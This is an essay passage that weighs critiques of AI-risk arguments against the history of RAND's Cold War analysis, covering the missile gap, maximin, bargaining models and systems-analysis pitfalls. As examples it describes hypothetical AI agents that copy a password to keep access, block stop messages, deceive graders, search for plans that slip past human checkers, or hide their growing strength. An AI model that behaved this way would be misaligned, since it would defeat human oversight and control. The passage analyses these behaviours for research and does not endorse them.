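The overseas system is better when *p* is below 0.2, and the refuelling system is better when it is above. Wohlstetter and his co-authors recognized this dependence when they called reliance on overseas operating bases a gamble that Soviet atomic capabilities would be low and stay low. The probability of war itself matters if the choice of bases affects it, for instance because bombers that are easy to destroy on the ground tempt an enemy to strike first. It also matters when a government is deciding how much to spend on bombers.

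Other omissions limited what a reader could conclude. The study did not count military and economic aid to allies as part of the cost of overseas bases, and it treated politics mainly as a limit on which sites were available. Wohlstetter later defended a separate article on the subject in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He explained that he had dealt only with how the bases supported the deterrent force, and that their other military, political and economic roles were beyond his scope. He regarded overseas bases as indispensable, so it would have been a mistake to read his work as a case for closing them.

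The most serious limitation concerned warning time. The plan for protecting bombers in the United States relied mainly on evacuating them after radar had detected an attack. In the same year, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) reported in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against an intercontinental missile, which would arrive with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such a missile by the end of the decade. The assumption that radar would give enough warning, which was reasonable against aircraft, would then fail. But Wohlstetter and Hoffman had both worked on the study, and they had looked for this failure and found it. It was therefore not a blind spot, and the study does not support the charge that abstraction misled the strategists.

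### What a utility function leaves out

The expected-utility formula leaves out where the utilities came from, how much computation it requires, whether the utilities change with the situation, who else is watching the machine, and whether all the machine's values fit on one scale. Each omission matters to a different part of the AI risk argument.

How engineers trained the system matters most to premise 2, which says that its aim will differ from human aims. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that today's models acquire a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", during pre-training, when they learn from huge amounts of human writing. He says researchers believe the next stage selects among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. If so, an AI's aims may be much less alien than a paperclip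 maximizer's. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that it does not have to derive its methods entirely from its goal. That would weaken premise 3, which relies on this derivation to get from an innocent goal to the pursuit of power.

But a fuller account of training also adds dangers. Amodei notes that the human writing models are trained on includes many stories about AIs rebelling, and that a model might take them as a guide to its own behaviour. It might also conclude that it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players. Training history therefore makes premise 2 harder to establish by theory alone, but does not refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from this history, so they cannot be accused of omitting it.

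Limits on computation bear on premises 1 and 4. Omohundro's step count already showed that no real machine could follow the formula exactly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a common way of allowing for imperfect choice when modelling people, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability of making a choice *c* is proportional to

exp(β × EU(*c*))

where EU(*c*) is the choice's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option. With two options whose expected utilities differ by 1, the chance of picking the better one is about 73% when β is 1 and about 99% when β is 5.

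The paper objects that people's errors are not merely random. People settle for options that are good enough, and they misjudge high and low probabilities in systematic ways. If a machine also had systematic errors, it would be wrong to model it as a slightly noisy maximizer, and opponents who understood its errors could exploit them. That would weaken premise 4, under which the more capable agent prevails. But premise 4 compares the machine with people, who also have limited time and computing power, so the machine's limits alone are not reassuring.

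The institutions around a system also bear on premise 4. A utility function has no term for the company that can withdraw a model, or for other AIs that might help to stop it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's doubts about the hope of a balance of power among AIs. AI companies use similar training methods, so their systems may fail in similar ways, and many systems may derive from very few base models. Even a few misaligned copies could do great damage if the technology favoured attackers.

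Mowshowitz adds that people keep one another in check partly because each person can be in only one place, has limited mental capacity, and eventually dies. None of this applies to software that can run as many copies. This is a good reason not to assume that human institutions will work unchanged, but it doesn't show that no institution will work. A critic who appeals to institutions to weaken premise 4 has to name a mechanism, such as monitoring by a differently trained system, and show that it would work against a more capable opponent.

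Values that cannot be put on a single scale are called incommensurable. They bear directly on premise 1 because an agent with such values cannot compare every pair of options, so it fails the first condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. For example, an agent might score options separately for knowledge and safety, and prefer one option to another only when it is at least as good on both scales and better on one. If option A scores 3 for knowledge and 1 for safety, and option B scores 1 and 3, the agent has no preference between them. If A's knowledge score then rises to 3.1, the agent prefers the improved A to the original but still has no preference between the improved A and B.

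This shows that A and B were not equal in value, because if they were, the small improvement would have decided the choice. No single utility function can represent these preferences, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists alternatives, including utilities with several components, as in this example, and utilities given as a range. It also proposes tool-like AI systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but not across everything. A machine built this way might have no preference between carrying on and being switched off, which would weaken premise 3 as well.

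Incommensurability in human values, by contrast, strengthens premise 2. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a reward function may fail to capture even one person's values, so learning such functions is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. If so, an AI that faithfully maximized the best available score would still have aims that differed from human ones. The same criticism of utility theory makes it less likely that an AI will be a maximizer, but more alarming if someone builds one.

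### One aim or a hundred

A 2026 dispute concerned whether the optimizer model also leaves out the variety of an AI's aims. Amodei attacked the claim that training will inevitably produce an AI that seeks power. As he reconstructs the argument, engineers train a model on many tasks, power helps with nearly all of them, and the model learns to seek power in general. It then treats the real world as one more task. He calls this a vague conceptual argument about incentives that people have mistaken for proof. He says one of its hidden assumptions is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner", meaning that they choose actions purely for their results.

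The Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it a common misconception that the argument for AI risk depends on a superintelligence having a single goal. It quoted a reply by Yudkowsky, which Mowshowitz reproduces, that "the number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything". Yudkowsky wrote that he and others had talked about a machine with one aim because the mechanics are easier to explain that way. He said a machine that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would give exactly the same results.

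Yudkowsky's example of a more complicated aim gives 2 points for each paperclip, 3 for each staple and 1,000 for each giant mechanical clock. Suppose a kilogram of steel makes 1,000 paperclips (2,000 points), 3,000 staples (9,000 points) or a thousandth of a clock (1 point). The machine turns all its steel into staples, and another kilogram always raises its score. Adding more products could change what the machine makes, but more steel would still raise its score. Yudkowsky is right on this point, and premise 3 does not need a single aim.

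What the aims are and how they combine can still make a large difference. Yudkowsky allows for terms that level off at different rates, so that each extra clock or staple counts for less as they pile up. Suppose that a machine divides its resources between manufactured objects and human welfare, and that its utility is

U = 0.99 × log(*m*) + 0.01 × log(*h*)

where *m* is the amount it spends on objects and *h* the amount it spends on people. It gets the highest score by spending exactly 1% of its resources on people. If it controlled the solar system, that would be far more than humanity uses now. Without the logarithms, it would spend everything on whichever use gave more utility per unit of resources, and people could get nothing.

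Yudkowsky thinks an uncontrolled training process has almost no chance of giving an AI an aim anything like human flourishing. In his view, having many aims barely improves the odds, just as a hundred monkeys typing at random are for practical purposes no more likely than one to produce Shakespeare. Training on human text could make human values vastly more likely and still leave them very unlikely. Monkeys that typed common English letter combinations would similarly improve their odds without ever producing *Hamlet*.

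The comparison depends on its assumption about the starting odds. Amodei holds that models draw their motives from human writing, which would make some concern for people a common part of those motives rather than a lucky accident. That concern could still be distorted, or too weak to affect what the machine does. This part of the dispute is about premise 2 and the results of training, and it would be the same whether the machine had one aim or many.

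Yudkowsky's point about number does not address the other half of Amodei's complaint, about the clean pursuit of results, but Mowshowitz does. He argues that power is useful for any goal it does not directly contradict, and that even a machine guided by virtues or rules would conclude that it should become more powerful, though a rule-following machine might do so only within its rules. That qualification matters because a machine that gathers resources only in permitted ways and accepts shutdown is not the machine described in premise 3.

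In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith argues that much of the safety people get from shaping an AI's motives will depend on the AI rejecting certain actions, such as escaping human control, rather than on it sharing their long-term goals. Its reasons need not resemble human ones, as long as they work in every dangerous situation the AI actually encounters. A utility function that scores only the final outcome leaves out this kind of motive, because it gives an outcome the same score however the AI brought it about.

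Amodei defends what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimistic position. He argues that AI models already develop many strange behaviours, that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. He also expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. His argument requires only some dangerous cases, so premise 1 doesn't have to hold for capable AI in general. It also supports only the weaker conclusion that catastrophe is a real possibility, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say it will happen.

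### Aims that change with context

A machine with a hundred aims may still want the same hundred things in every situation. A critic can therefore accept Yudkowsky's point about number and object that the argument really depends on aims that stay fixed. The standard optimizer model uses a function U(state), which gives each state of the world a score. The alternative is U(state, context), in which the score also depends on the situation in which the agent is choosing, including its instructions, its memory and what has just happened. The standard model is the special case in which, for every state *s* and any two contexts *c* and *c*′,

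U(*s*, *c*) = U(*s*, *c*′)

Suppose an accounts department trains two AI agents to gather invoices, enter them in a ledger, check the ledger and file a report. The first agent wants a filed report throughout, and takes the earlier steps because they lead to it. The second wants only the result of the step it is on. While gathering invoices, it wants a complete set, and once it has them, it wants them in the ledger. Both agents take the same steps in the same order, so their training records are identical.

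Now suppose that, while gathering invoices, each agent learns that an administrator will withdraw its access to the filing system that afternoon. The first agent has a reason to act immediately, perhaps by copying a password, because losing access would prevent the outcome it wants. The second doesn't, because nothing it wants at that moment depends on the filing system. When it reaches the last step, it too will want a way around the block, but it will have had no reason to prepare one. Aims that change with context therefore weaken premise 3 most for long plans to gather resources and prevent interference well before they matter, which are the plans the argument most depends on.

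Yudkowsky's side has a good reply, based on Bostrom's list of things that most agents would seek, which includes keeping their present goals. Suppose that while a third agent is working, it wants the report filed, but it loses all interest in the report when someone tells it to stop. While working, it can foresee that a message to stop would change what it wants and leave the report unfiled. Because it still wants the report filed, it has a reason to block the message. So changing aims are not enough to make an agent safe. Its safety also depends on how far ahead its aims reach in each context and whether it can act to protect them. The second agent is safer than the third because its present aim never extends past the next step.

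A defender might also try to save the standard model by counting context as part of the state. The second agent would then maximize one fixed function that gives a high score to entering invoices when it has just gathered them, to checking the ledger when it has just filled it, and so on. This is mathematically legitimate, but any behaviour can be described this way. Premise 1 becomes true of every machine, and premise 3 no longer follows from it, because an agent that maximizes such a function has no general reason to want resources or survival. The AI risk argument depends on the narrower claim that an AI will want much the same outcomes tomorrow as today. Leaving context out of the formula is an abstraction, but anyone who uses the formula to predict a long campaign for power is asserting that context makes little difference.

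That assertion does not seem to come from RAND's study of bases. Wohlstetter and colleagues valued a flexible system partly because they expected the bombers to serve several strategic objectives in a variety of contingencies.

How much context matters depends on how persistent an AI's aims are. Suppose a plan to take power has 20 stages, each in a new situation, and the aim behind it has an independent 90% chance of surviving each change. The aim then has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of lasting to the end. If the chance of surviving each change is 99%, that rises to about 82%. Researchers have begun to measure how consistent models' aims are, and even small differences are worth measuring because their effects compound over many stages. An average can also mislead when many copies of a model are running. Amodei expects a powerful AI to run as millions of copies. If a thousand of them began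 such a plan, a 12% chance would leave about 120 still pursuing it at the last stage, unless something had stopped them first.

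## Worst-case reasoning: planning for the worst and predicting it

Worst-case reasoning assumes that whatever can go wrong will. This is often a sensible way to plan, as when sailors wear life jackets without expecting to fall overboard. Using the same assumption to argue about what will happen is riskier, because the mere possibility of a disaster is not evidence that it will occur. Critics suspect that people who expect AI to destroy humanity have gone from planning for the worst to predicting it, as American officials did in the 1950s when they estimated how many missiles the Soviets had.

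### Maximin and expected value

The strictest version of worst-case planning is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose a farmer can plant either a hardy crop or a tender one that a frost would kill. The numbers are utilities, and the chance of frost is 10%.

| | Frost | No frost | Worst outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardy crop** | 40 | 50 | 40 | 49 |
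| **Tender crop** | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Maximin selects the hardy crop, because its worst outcome is 40 and the tender crop's is 0. The tender crop has the higher expected utility as long as the chance of frost is below about 56%. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so it would select the hardy crop even if frost came once in a million years.

The rule makes more sense against an opponent. If a rival controlled the weather and wanted the harvest to fail, planting the tender crop would guarantee a frost. American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, a history of RAND's early years, describes game theory as working out the opponent's best strategy and preparing for it, which may give up the largest gain but avoids the largest loss. So it matters whether the danger is more like a rival who reacts to the farmer's choice or more like ordinary weather.

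The optimizer model does not use maximin, because an expected-utility maximizer weighs every outcome by its probability. The charge of worst-case reasoning therefore concerns the people who argue about AI, not the machine they describe. These people also don't need maximin to justify expensive precautions. If losing the tender crop would ruin the farmer, with a utility of −1,000, the expected utility of planting it falls to −10, and the hardy crop is the better choice under both rules.

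### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had not yet matched either achievement (RealClearHistory, *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare*, 2021). In November a presidential committee reviewing nuclear policy, led by Horace Rowan Gaither, warned that the Soviet Union could have a "significant" ICBM force by the end of 1959, and that a surprise attack might then destroy American bombers on the ground.

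The intelligence agencies quantified the threat. Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the forecasts, reviewed them in a 1968 paper preserved in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The final figure below comes from historians at the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
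| February 1960 | 140 to 200 probable in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in operation |
| Historians' later figure for 1961 | 4 |

In an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Stoertz recalled that analysts had chosen round numbers of missiles, such as 100 and 500, and estimated the earliest dates by which the Soviets might have that many. Those dates assumed a crash programme that had top priority and went well, so the figure of 500 was never a forecast of the most likely outcome. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the public then compared what the Soviets could build with what the United States planned to build. This made it look as if the Soviets had a dangerous lead, although they never had more ICBMs deployed than the United States during those years.

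In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the new estimate dealt with probable Soviet forces instead of theoretical ones. Opponents accused the administration of trying to read the Russian mind. When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, refused to discuss the estimate with senators, Stuart Symington asked him to divide 36 by 12. According to the historian John Prados, who told the story at the JFK Library, the next day's *New York Times* reported that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage.

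Forecasting what was probable instead of what was possible removed most of the error, but the new forecast was still 35 to 50 times too high. Worst-case reasoning therefore explains only part of the mistake, and how analysts treated missing evidence explains another part. Spy planes could photograph only a small fraction of Soviet territory, so analysts decided that failing to find missiles did not show that there were none. That was reasonable for places nobody had searched, but it meant that their forecasts barely changed after years of finding nothing.

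They also filled the gaps in their evidence with assumptions about what the Soviets wanted. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls this mirror-imaging. American analysts assumed that the Soviet Union, like the United States, would want a large intercontinental force, and that its industry could build one as quickly as American industry could. But until 1960, Soviet missiles belonged to the army's Ground Forces, which had little interest in attacking other continents. The country was also spending more on air defence than on long-range attack. In 1958, its leaders decided to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs while they developed a better one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hid this weakness by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

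American analysts had already kept their belief about Soviet aims through one refutation. In the mid-1950s, they expected the Soviets to build about 500 long-range bombers, partly because the same planes had flown past repeatedly at an air show. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be making so many. The journalist Fred Kaplan told the JFK Library audience that analysts explained the missing bombers by assuming the Soviets were building 500 missiles instead. British analysts forecast the ICBM programme more accurately from much the same raw intelligence, which suggests that the American errors came more from assumptions than from a shortage of facts.

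It is hard to say how much harm the mistake did. The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although its leaders knew by the spring of 1961 that there was no gap. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst working at the Pentagon at the time, told The Real News Network that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, could justify only about 400 but feared impeachment if he asked for fewer than 1,000. The mistake had created a political demand for missiles that continued after it was corrected. Ellsberg also thinks the United States and the Soviet Union missed a chance to keep their missile forces very small.

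The historian Tim Naftali connects the affair to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In his account, an American official publicly exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and Khrushchev responded by pressuring the United States all over the world.

Assuming the best was no safer than assuming the worst. In the later 1960s McNamara hoped that American restraint would persuade the Soviet Union to stop competing. The Strategy Bridge recounts that by the early 1970s Soviet long-range missiles outnumbered American ones and could carry much heavier loads. The pessimists had correctly predicted a large Soviet force but were wrong about when it would come.

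### Who was responsible

A board under the director of central intelligence, not RAND, drafted these forecasts from contributions by all the intelligence agencies, and the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force often dissented with higher numbers and the Army with lower ones. But even the Air Force agreed that the Soviets were unlikely to have more than 200 ICBMs in mid-1961, according to the text in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. Some officers thought there were far more. Ellsberg was told that in August 1961 the general in charge of the American bomber force thought the Soviets had 1,000.

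The Air Force stood to gain from high estimates, because a larger Soviet force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles. Stoertz, who knew many of the officers, thought most of them were sincere. They considered a large intercontinental force sensible for any great power, so they expected the Soviets to build one. He thought, though, that they held on to their first estimate for too long. Politicians also used the figures, including John F. Kennedy, who campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

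RAND believed the forecasts and built on them. Ellsberg recalls that his colleagues took the missile gap for granted and regarded President Eisenhower, who doubted it, as a doddering old man. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) complained that defence policy had almost returned to the assumptions of the time before Sputnik. The following year, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* called for a faster increase in weapons that could survive an attack. Only a handful of people at RAND had clearance to know about the spy satellites that eventually settled the question. In the late 1960s, other RAND analysts, including the future defense secretary James Schlesinger, became leading critics of the habit of treating Soviet planners as if they were Americans.

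The forecasters' error also did not come from expected-utility theory, which would have required them to consider how likely each number was. If they had given 500 missiles a 5% probability and 10 missiles a 95% probability, the expected number would have been 34.5. Participants in the public debate used the largest number without its probability. If people who warn about AI are doing the same, they are repeating a Cold War mistake, but they did not inherit it with the mathematics of the optimizer model.

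### Four reasons to assume the worst

Computer security specialists learn to ask how a determined attacker could make a system fail, and to trust it only when they have a strong argument that no attack will work. Yudkowsky calls this habit the "security mindset" and wants AI researchers to adopt it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agrees that researchers should sometimes assume the worst, but argues that they often confuse different reasons for doing so. Four of the reasons he lists matter most here.

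**An adversary is searching for failures.** Shlegeris imagines ten intelligent people checking the plans of a misaligned AI for hidden dangers. The AI will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, so it is no comfort that harmful plans are rare. Suppose that 1% of the possible plans are harmful. Someone who picks one at random has a 1% chance of picking a harmful plan. An adversary who examines 1,000 plans, each with an independent 1% chance of being harmful, finds at least one with a probability of

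1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%

If the human checkers catch 99% of harmful plans, the risk from one random plan falls from 1% to 0.01%. But if the adversary knows which harmful plans will get past the checkers, it still has about a 10% chance of finding one among 1,000 plans, and with 100,000 plans to examine, its chance is again above 99.9%. Partial protection therefore works much better against accidents than against an adversary that can keep searching.

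This calculation assumes that the plans are independent. If all 1,000 are small variations on the same harmless idea, examining more of them won't turn up a harmful plan. The calculation also assumes that the searcher can recognize a harmful plan and wants to use it.

**Most possibilities are bad.** If nearly all the possible outcomes are bad, a bad one is likely even without an adversary looking for it. Shlegeris's example comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which argues that there are more ways for training to produce a deceptive AI than a reliably well-intentioned one. This kind of argument depends heavily on the proportion of bad outcomes. If half of the AIs that training might produce were safe, there would be a 50% chance of getting a safe one, whereas an adversary choosing among them would always pick a dangerous one.

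**A solution should work in general.** Cryptographers design codes as if someone were reading every message. They don't believe this is usually true, but a code that works under constant surveillance also works without it. AI researchers sometimes do the same, for instance by designing a training method as if they had no tools for seeing inside a model. That assumption is not evidence that such tools will never exist.

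**Effort matters most in certain worlds.** Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety research advances. The effect of a little more research is then proportional to

P × (1 − P)

where P is the probability of catastrophe. This equals 0.25 when P is 50% but only 0.0099 when P is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good in the middle of the curve. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should therefore concentrate on situations that are worse than expected. But someone who thinks it nearly certain should concentrate on situations that are *better* than expected. Yudkowsky can't use this reason to justify pessimistic assumptions, and Shlegeris credits him with making the same point himself.

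Shlegeris adds that many unlikely failures can add up to a likely one. He doesn't expect a terrorist to infiltrate the staff who label an AI's training data, but he thinks there may be 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 39%, which is a good reason to work on each of them.

### Whether training is an adversary

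Stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that trains a modern AI, searches an enormous number of possible models for one that scores well. But Shlegeris points out that the procedure isn't trying to kill anyone. If a few dangerous models could pass every test, the risk depends on how common they are among the models that training might produce. The adversary appears only after training has produced a misaligned AI, which can then look for ways around people's defences.

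Shlegeris admits that he confused these two situations until shortly before he wrote the essay. His admission is better evidence for the critics than an outsider's criticism of the field's habits. Distinguishing the two situations also weakens a common argument for pessimism, because training isn't likely to produce a dangerous model that passes the tests just because such a model could exist.

Training may still favour dangerous models without aiming at harm. If a model can raise its score by deceiving the people who grade it, then a search for high scores is partly a search for deception. Suppose again that 1% of possible models are dangerous. If training is ten times as likely to settle on any given dangerous model as on any given safe one, the risk is

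(10 × 0.01) / (10 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 9%

If 1% of possible models are dangerous, and training is 1,000 times as likely to settle on any given dangerous model as on any given safe one, the risk is about 91%. A pessimist therefore has to show that training strongly favours dangerous models or that such models are very common, but doesn't have to show that training is an enemy. Both claims are about how training works, and the security mindset alone cannot establish them.

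### From "prepare for this" to "this will happen"

Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with a simpler way to divide the reasons, into those that bear on when to believe things will go badly and those that bear on where to direct one's efforts. An adversary's search, or a pool of mostly bad possibilities, is a reason to expect a bad outcome. The wish for a general solution, or for the most useful place to work, is only a reason to prepare for a bad outcome. Critics should look for arguments that begin with a reason to prepare and end with a prediction. In the public debate over the missile gap, people made this mistake when they treated the 500 missiles the Soviets could build as 500 they would have.

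Yudkowsky's proposal to enforce a ban on advanced AI by military force is a good test. In a 2023 *Time* article, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Under an international treaty, countries would track the specialized chips used to train AI and limit how much computing power anyone could use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

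This looks like maximin, but Yudkowsky's argument relies on extinction being likely, not just possible. He said that if people build a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone will die. If extinction is that likely, an ordinary expected-utility calculation can also favour drastic action. Suppose that an air strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, that the war would be half as bad as extinction, and that the strike would remove a tenth of the risk from AI. If extinction counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from the strike is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. If the chance that AI will cause extinction is 99%, the expected benefit is 0.099, about four times the loss. If the chance is 10%, the benefit is only 0.01 and the strike does more harm than good. With these invented numbers, the strike makes sense only if the risk from AI is above 25%.

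Yudkowsky therefore bases a precaution on a prediction, the reverse of the mistake in the missile gap. His proposal is no stronger than that prediction, so someone who rejects the prediction can reject the air strikes without denying that AI is dangerous.

The missile gap does raise a practical difficulty for the proposal, because governments would have to act on intelligence about what other countries were building in secret. Even after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, Stoertz told WGBH, some Air Force officers maintained that an ICBM site could look like anything and that hundreds might be hidden. A government that treated every unexplained building as a possible data centre could start a war by mistake, while one that demanded proof might act too late. The calculation above leaves out the chance of bombing the wrong target. Including it would reduce the expected benefit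 and might leave the risk of war unchanged.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, passes the same test in one respect. Its title is a prediction, and they support it with reasons to expect disaster. They argue that training will probably produce aims its engineers did not intend, which is a claim that most possibilities are bad, and that a superintelligence would defeat any attempt to stop it, which is a claim about an adversary. Critics who accuse them of turning a precaution into a forecast have misread the book.

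*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a prediction, so it has to meet a higher standard than a precaution does. A government may reasonably prepare for a danger that has a 10% chance of happening, but a prediction that everyone will die needs a probability close to 100%. If each of the AI risk argument's four premises had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all four were true would be only about 66%. To reach 95%, each would need a probability of almost 99%. A 66% probability would still justify great alarm, but it wouldn't justify the certainty of the book's title. A separate problem is whether anyone could test such a prediction before it came true.

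### Bargaining instead of fighting

The pessimists' conclusion also depends on what happens after a powerful AI comes to want something people have. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein points out that most conflicts do not end in war. He uses a model from international relations in which two rational parties either divide a pot of resources or fight over it. War destroys part of the pot, so there should be some division that both prefer to fighting.

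Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning and *d* the proportion of the pot that war would destroy. By fighting, the AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*) of the pot and people can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole pot. Both sides prefer peace if the AI's share lies between

*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If the AI has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, any division that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is better for both sides than war. Even if the AI has a 90% chance of winning, an 80/20 split in its favor is better for both sides than war, which would leave the AI with an expected 72% and people with 8%. A misaligned AI that maximizes expected utility could therefore have good reason to leave people alone. This argument uses rational-choice theory, the critics' main target, against the pessimists' conclusion,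 so the theory is not inherently pessimistic.

Goldstein himself thinks war between humans and AIs is a serious risk, because two rational parties can fail to reach a bargain if they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. AI makes both problems worse. An AI's abilities are hard to measure, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning while people think they have a 90% chance. If war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, the AI will demand at least 48% of the original total and people at least 72%. Those demands add up to 120%, so no division satisfies both.

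Trust is difficult because an AI may become much stronger after it has made a bargain. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 30% this year and will be 90% next year, that each year brings a new pot of the same size, and that a war now would settle who gets both. War would again destroy 20% of each pot. By fighting now, people can expect 56% of each, or 1.12 pots. If they keep the peace, they could get at most the whole pot this year. Next year, a stronger AI could offer them as little as 8%, the share they would then expect from war. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 pots to them, so they attack now. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first or to conceal how quickly it is improving. Goldstein adds that a compromise over an off-switch would be especially hard to reach, because agreeing to have one would weaken the AI.

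Even a limited war might be hard to keep limited. Goldstein draws on Schelling, who argued that enemies restrain themselves by recognizing obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in return. Goldstein's suggested remedies include better ways of measuring what AIs can do, limiting how fast they improve, and giving them their own territory.

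The main reply to the bargaining argument is that it does not apply when one side is vastly more powerful. Goldstein accepts this and limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. People don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill, because they lose almost nothing by destroying it. In the model, if the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning and war would destroy only 0.1% of the resources at stake, the AI would fight rather than let people keep more than about 0.2%. As its chance of winning approaches 100% and the share that war would destroy approaches zero, the share it would leave people also approaches zero.

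Yudkowsky and Soares have this situation in mind when they compare a war against a superintelligence to cavalry facing a modern army. Their prediction can survive Goldstein's argument only if an AI reaches such an advantage before people and AIs have made a bargain that would still hold afterwards. If the AI's abilities rose very suddenly, there would be little time to make one. Even with the extra time a slower rise would allow, people would still have to decide whether to trust an AI that expected to be stronger next year.

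## Judgment: what the charge says about analysts and about machines

Deciding whether to trust an AI that will soon be stronger takes judgment. Critics say that Cold War rationality neglected judgment and that the AI risk argument does too. They may mean that analysts trust a formal model when they should trust experienced people, or that the optimizer model describes a machine without judgment and that no such machine could defeat humanity. The charge against analysts needs evidence about how people at RAND worked and how writers on AI risk work now. The objection about machines needs evidence about whether an artificial system that becomes skilled also develops sensible aims.

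### RAND on its own mistakes

RAND's analysts wrote a good deal about the limits of their methods. *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) distinguishes three kinds of conclusion. People reach an intuitive judgment from experience, without setting out their reasoning. In a considered opinion, they set out the steps, usually with numbers, so that others can examine them. A scientific fact is a conclusion others have confirmed by repeating the experiment or calculation. Kahn and Mann warned that a considered opinion may, at worst, be a long rationalization of a view its author already held.

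Kahn and Mann also explained when experience should count for more than analysis. Admiral Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar was forty years old and still as good as most of the ships in the battle. He had had a lifetime to learn how to fight with such ships, and a theorist could have taught him little. Much of the equipment in the Second World War was so new that nobody had experience with it, and analysts often found better ways to use it. Kahn and Mann did not expect this success to carry over to systems analysis, which planned for wars five to fifteen years away, with uncertain weapons and sometimes uncertain objectives. They wrote that competent and honest people often do badly at this work.

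One of Kahn and Mann's teaching examples shows how a model can mislead. Bombers have to cross a defended area and then get past the guns around an airfield. In their model, the attackers do better if they count their surviving planes and regroup after crossing the first defence. But the model treats that defence as a thin line with a safe space behind it. Kahn and Mann pointed out that real defences leave no such space, so planes that regrouped would spend longer under fire. They called this mistake "modelism". Their better-known paper of the same year, "Ten Common Pitfalls", began as "a diatribe against certain common practices", which they toned down before publication.

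E. S. Quade, who directed RAND's course on systems analysis for the Air Force, extended the list in Quade and Boucher's *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (1968). In one study, RAND used a computer to compare thousands of possible bombers and found that the number of engines greatly affected a plane's survival. But the designers had never specified a number. An artist had drawn as many engines as looked right, and the people gathering data had counted them. Another analyst wanted to send groups of 750 to 900 bombers to each target in turn. The model he used assumed that the defenders would spread their fire evenly over all the attackers, so in a large enough group no plane would take enough hits to be shot down.

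Quade also warned against letting a single model choose weapons, and quoted a comparison by Charles Hitch, an economist who had moved from RAND to the Pentagon. Yacht clubs use a formula to handicap boats of different designs, and some owners build freakish boats that do well under the formula but are bad at almost everything else. Hitch expected weapons contractors to exploit an analyst's score in the same way. AI developers now have this problem when an AI model scores well without doing the task they intended.

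Some of their colleagues went further. Alchian and Kessel (1954), in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, warned that such studies could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft. Fisher (1966), in *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis*, wrote that the method's purpose was to sharpen the decision maker's intuition and judgment. Strauch (1974), in *A Critical Assessment of Quantitative Methodology as a Policy Analysis Tool*, criticized the consequences of neglecting the limits of quantitative methods and tried to outline a theory of judgmental analysis.

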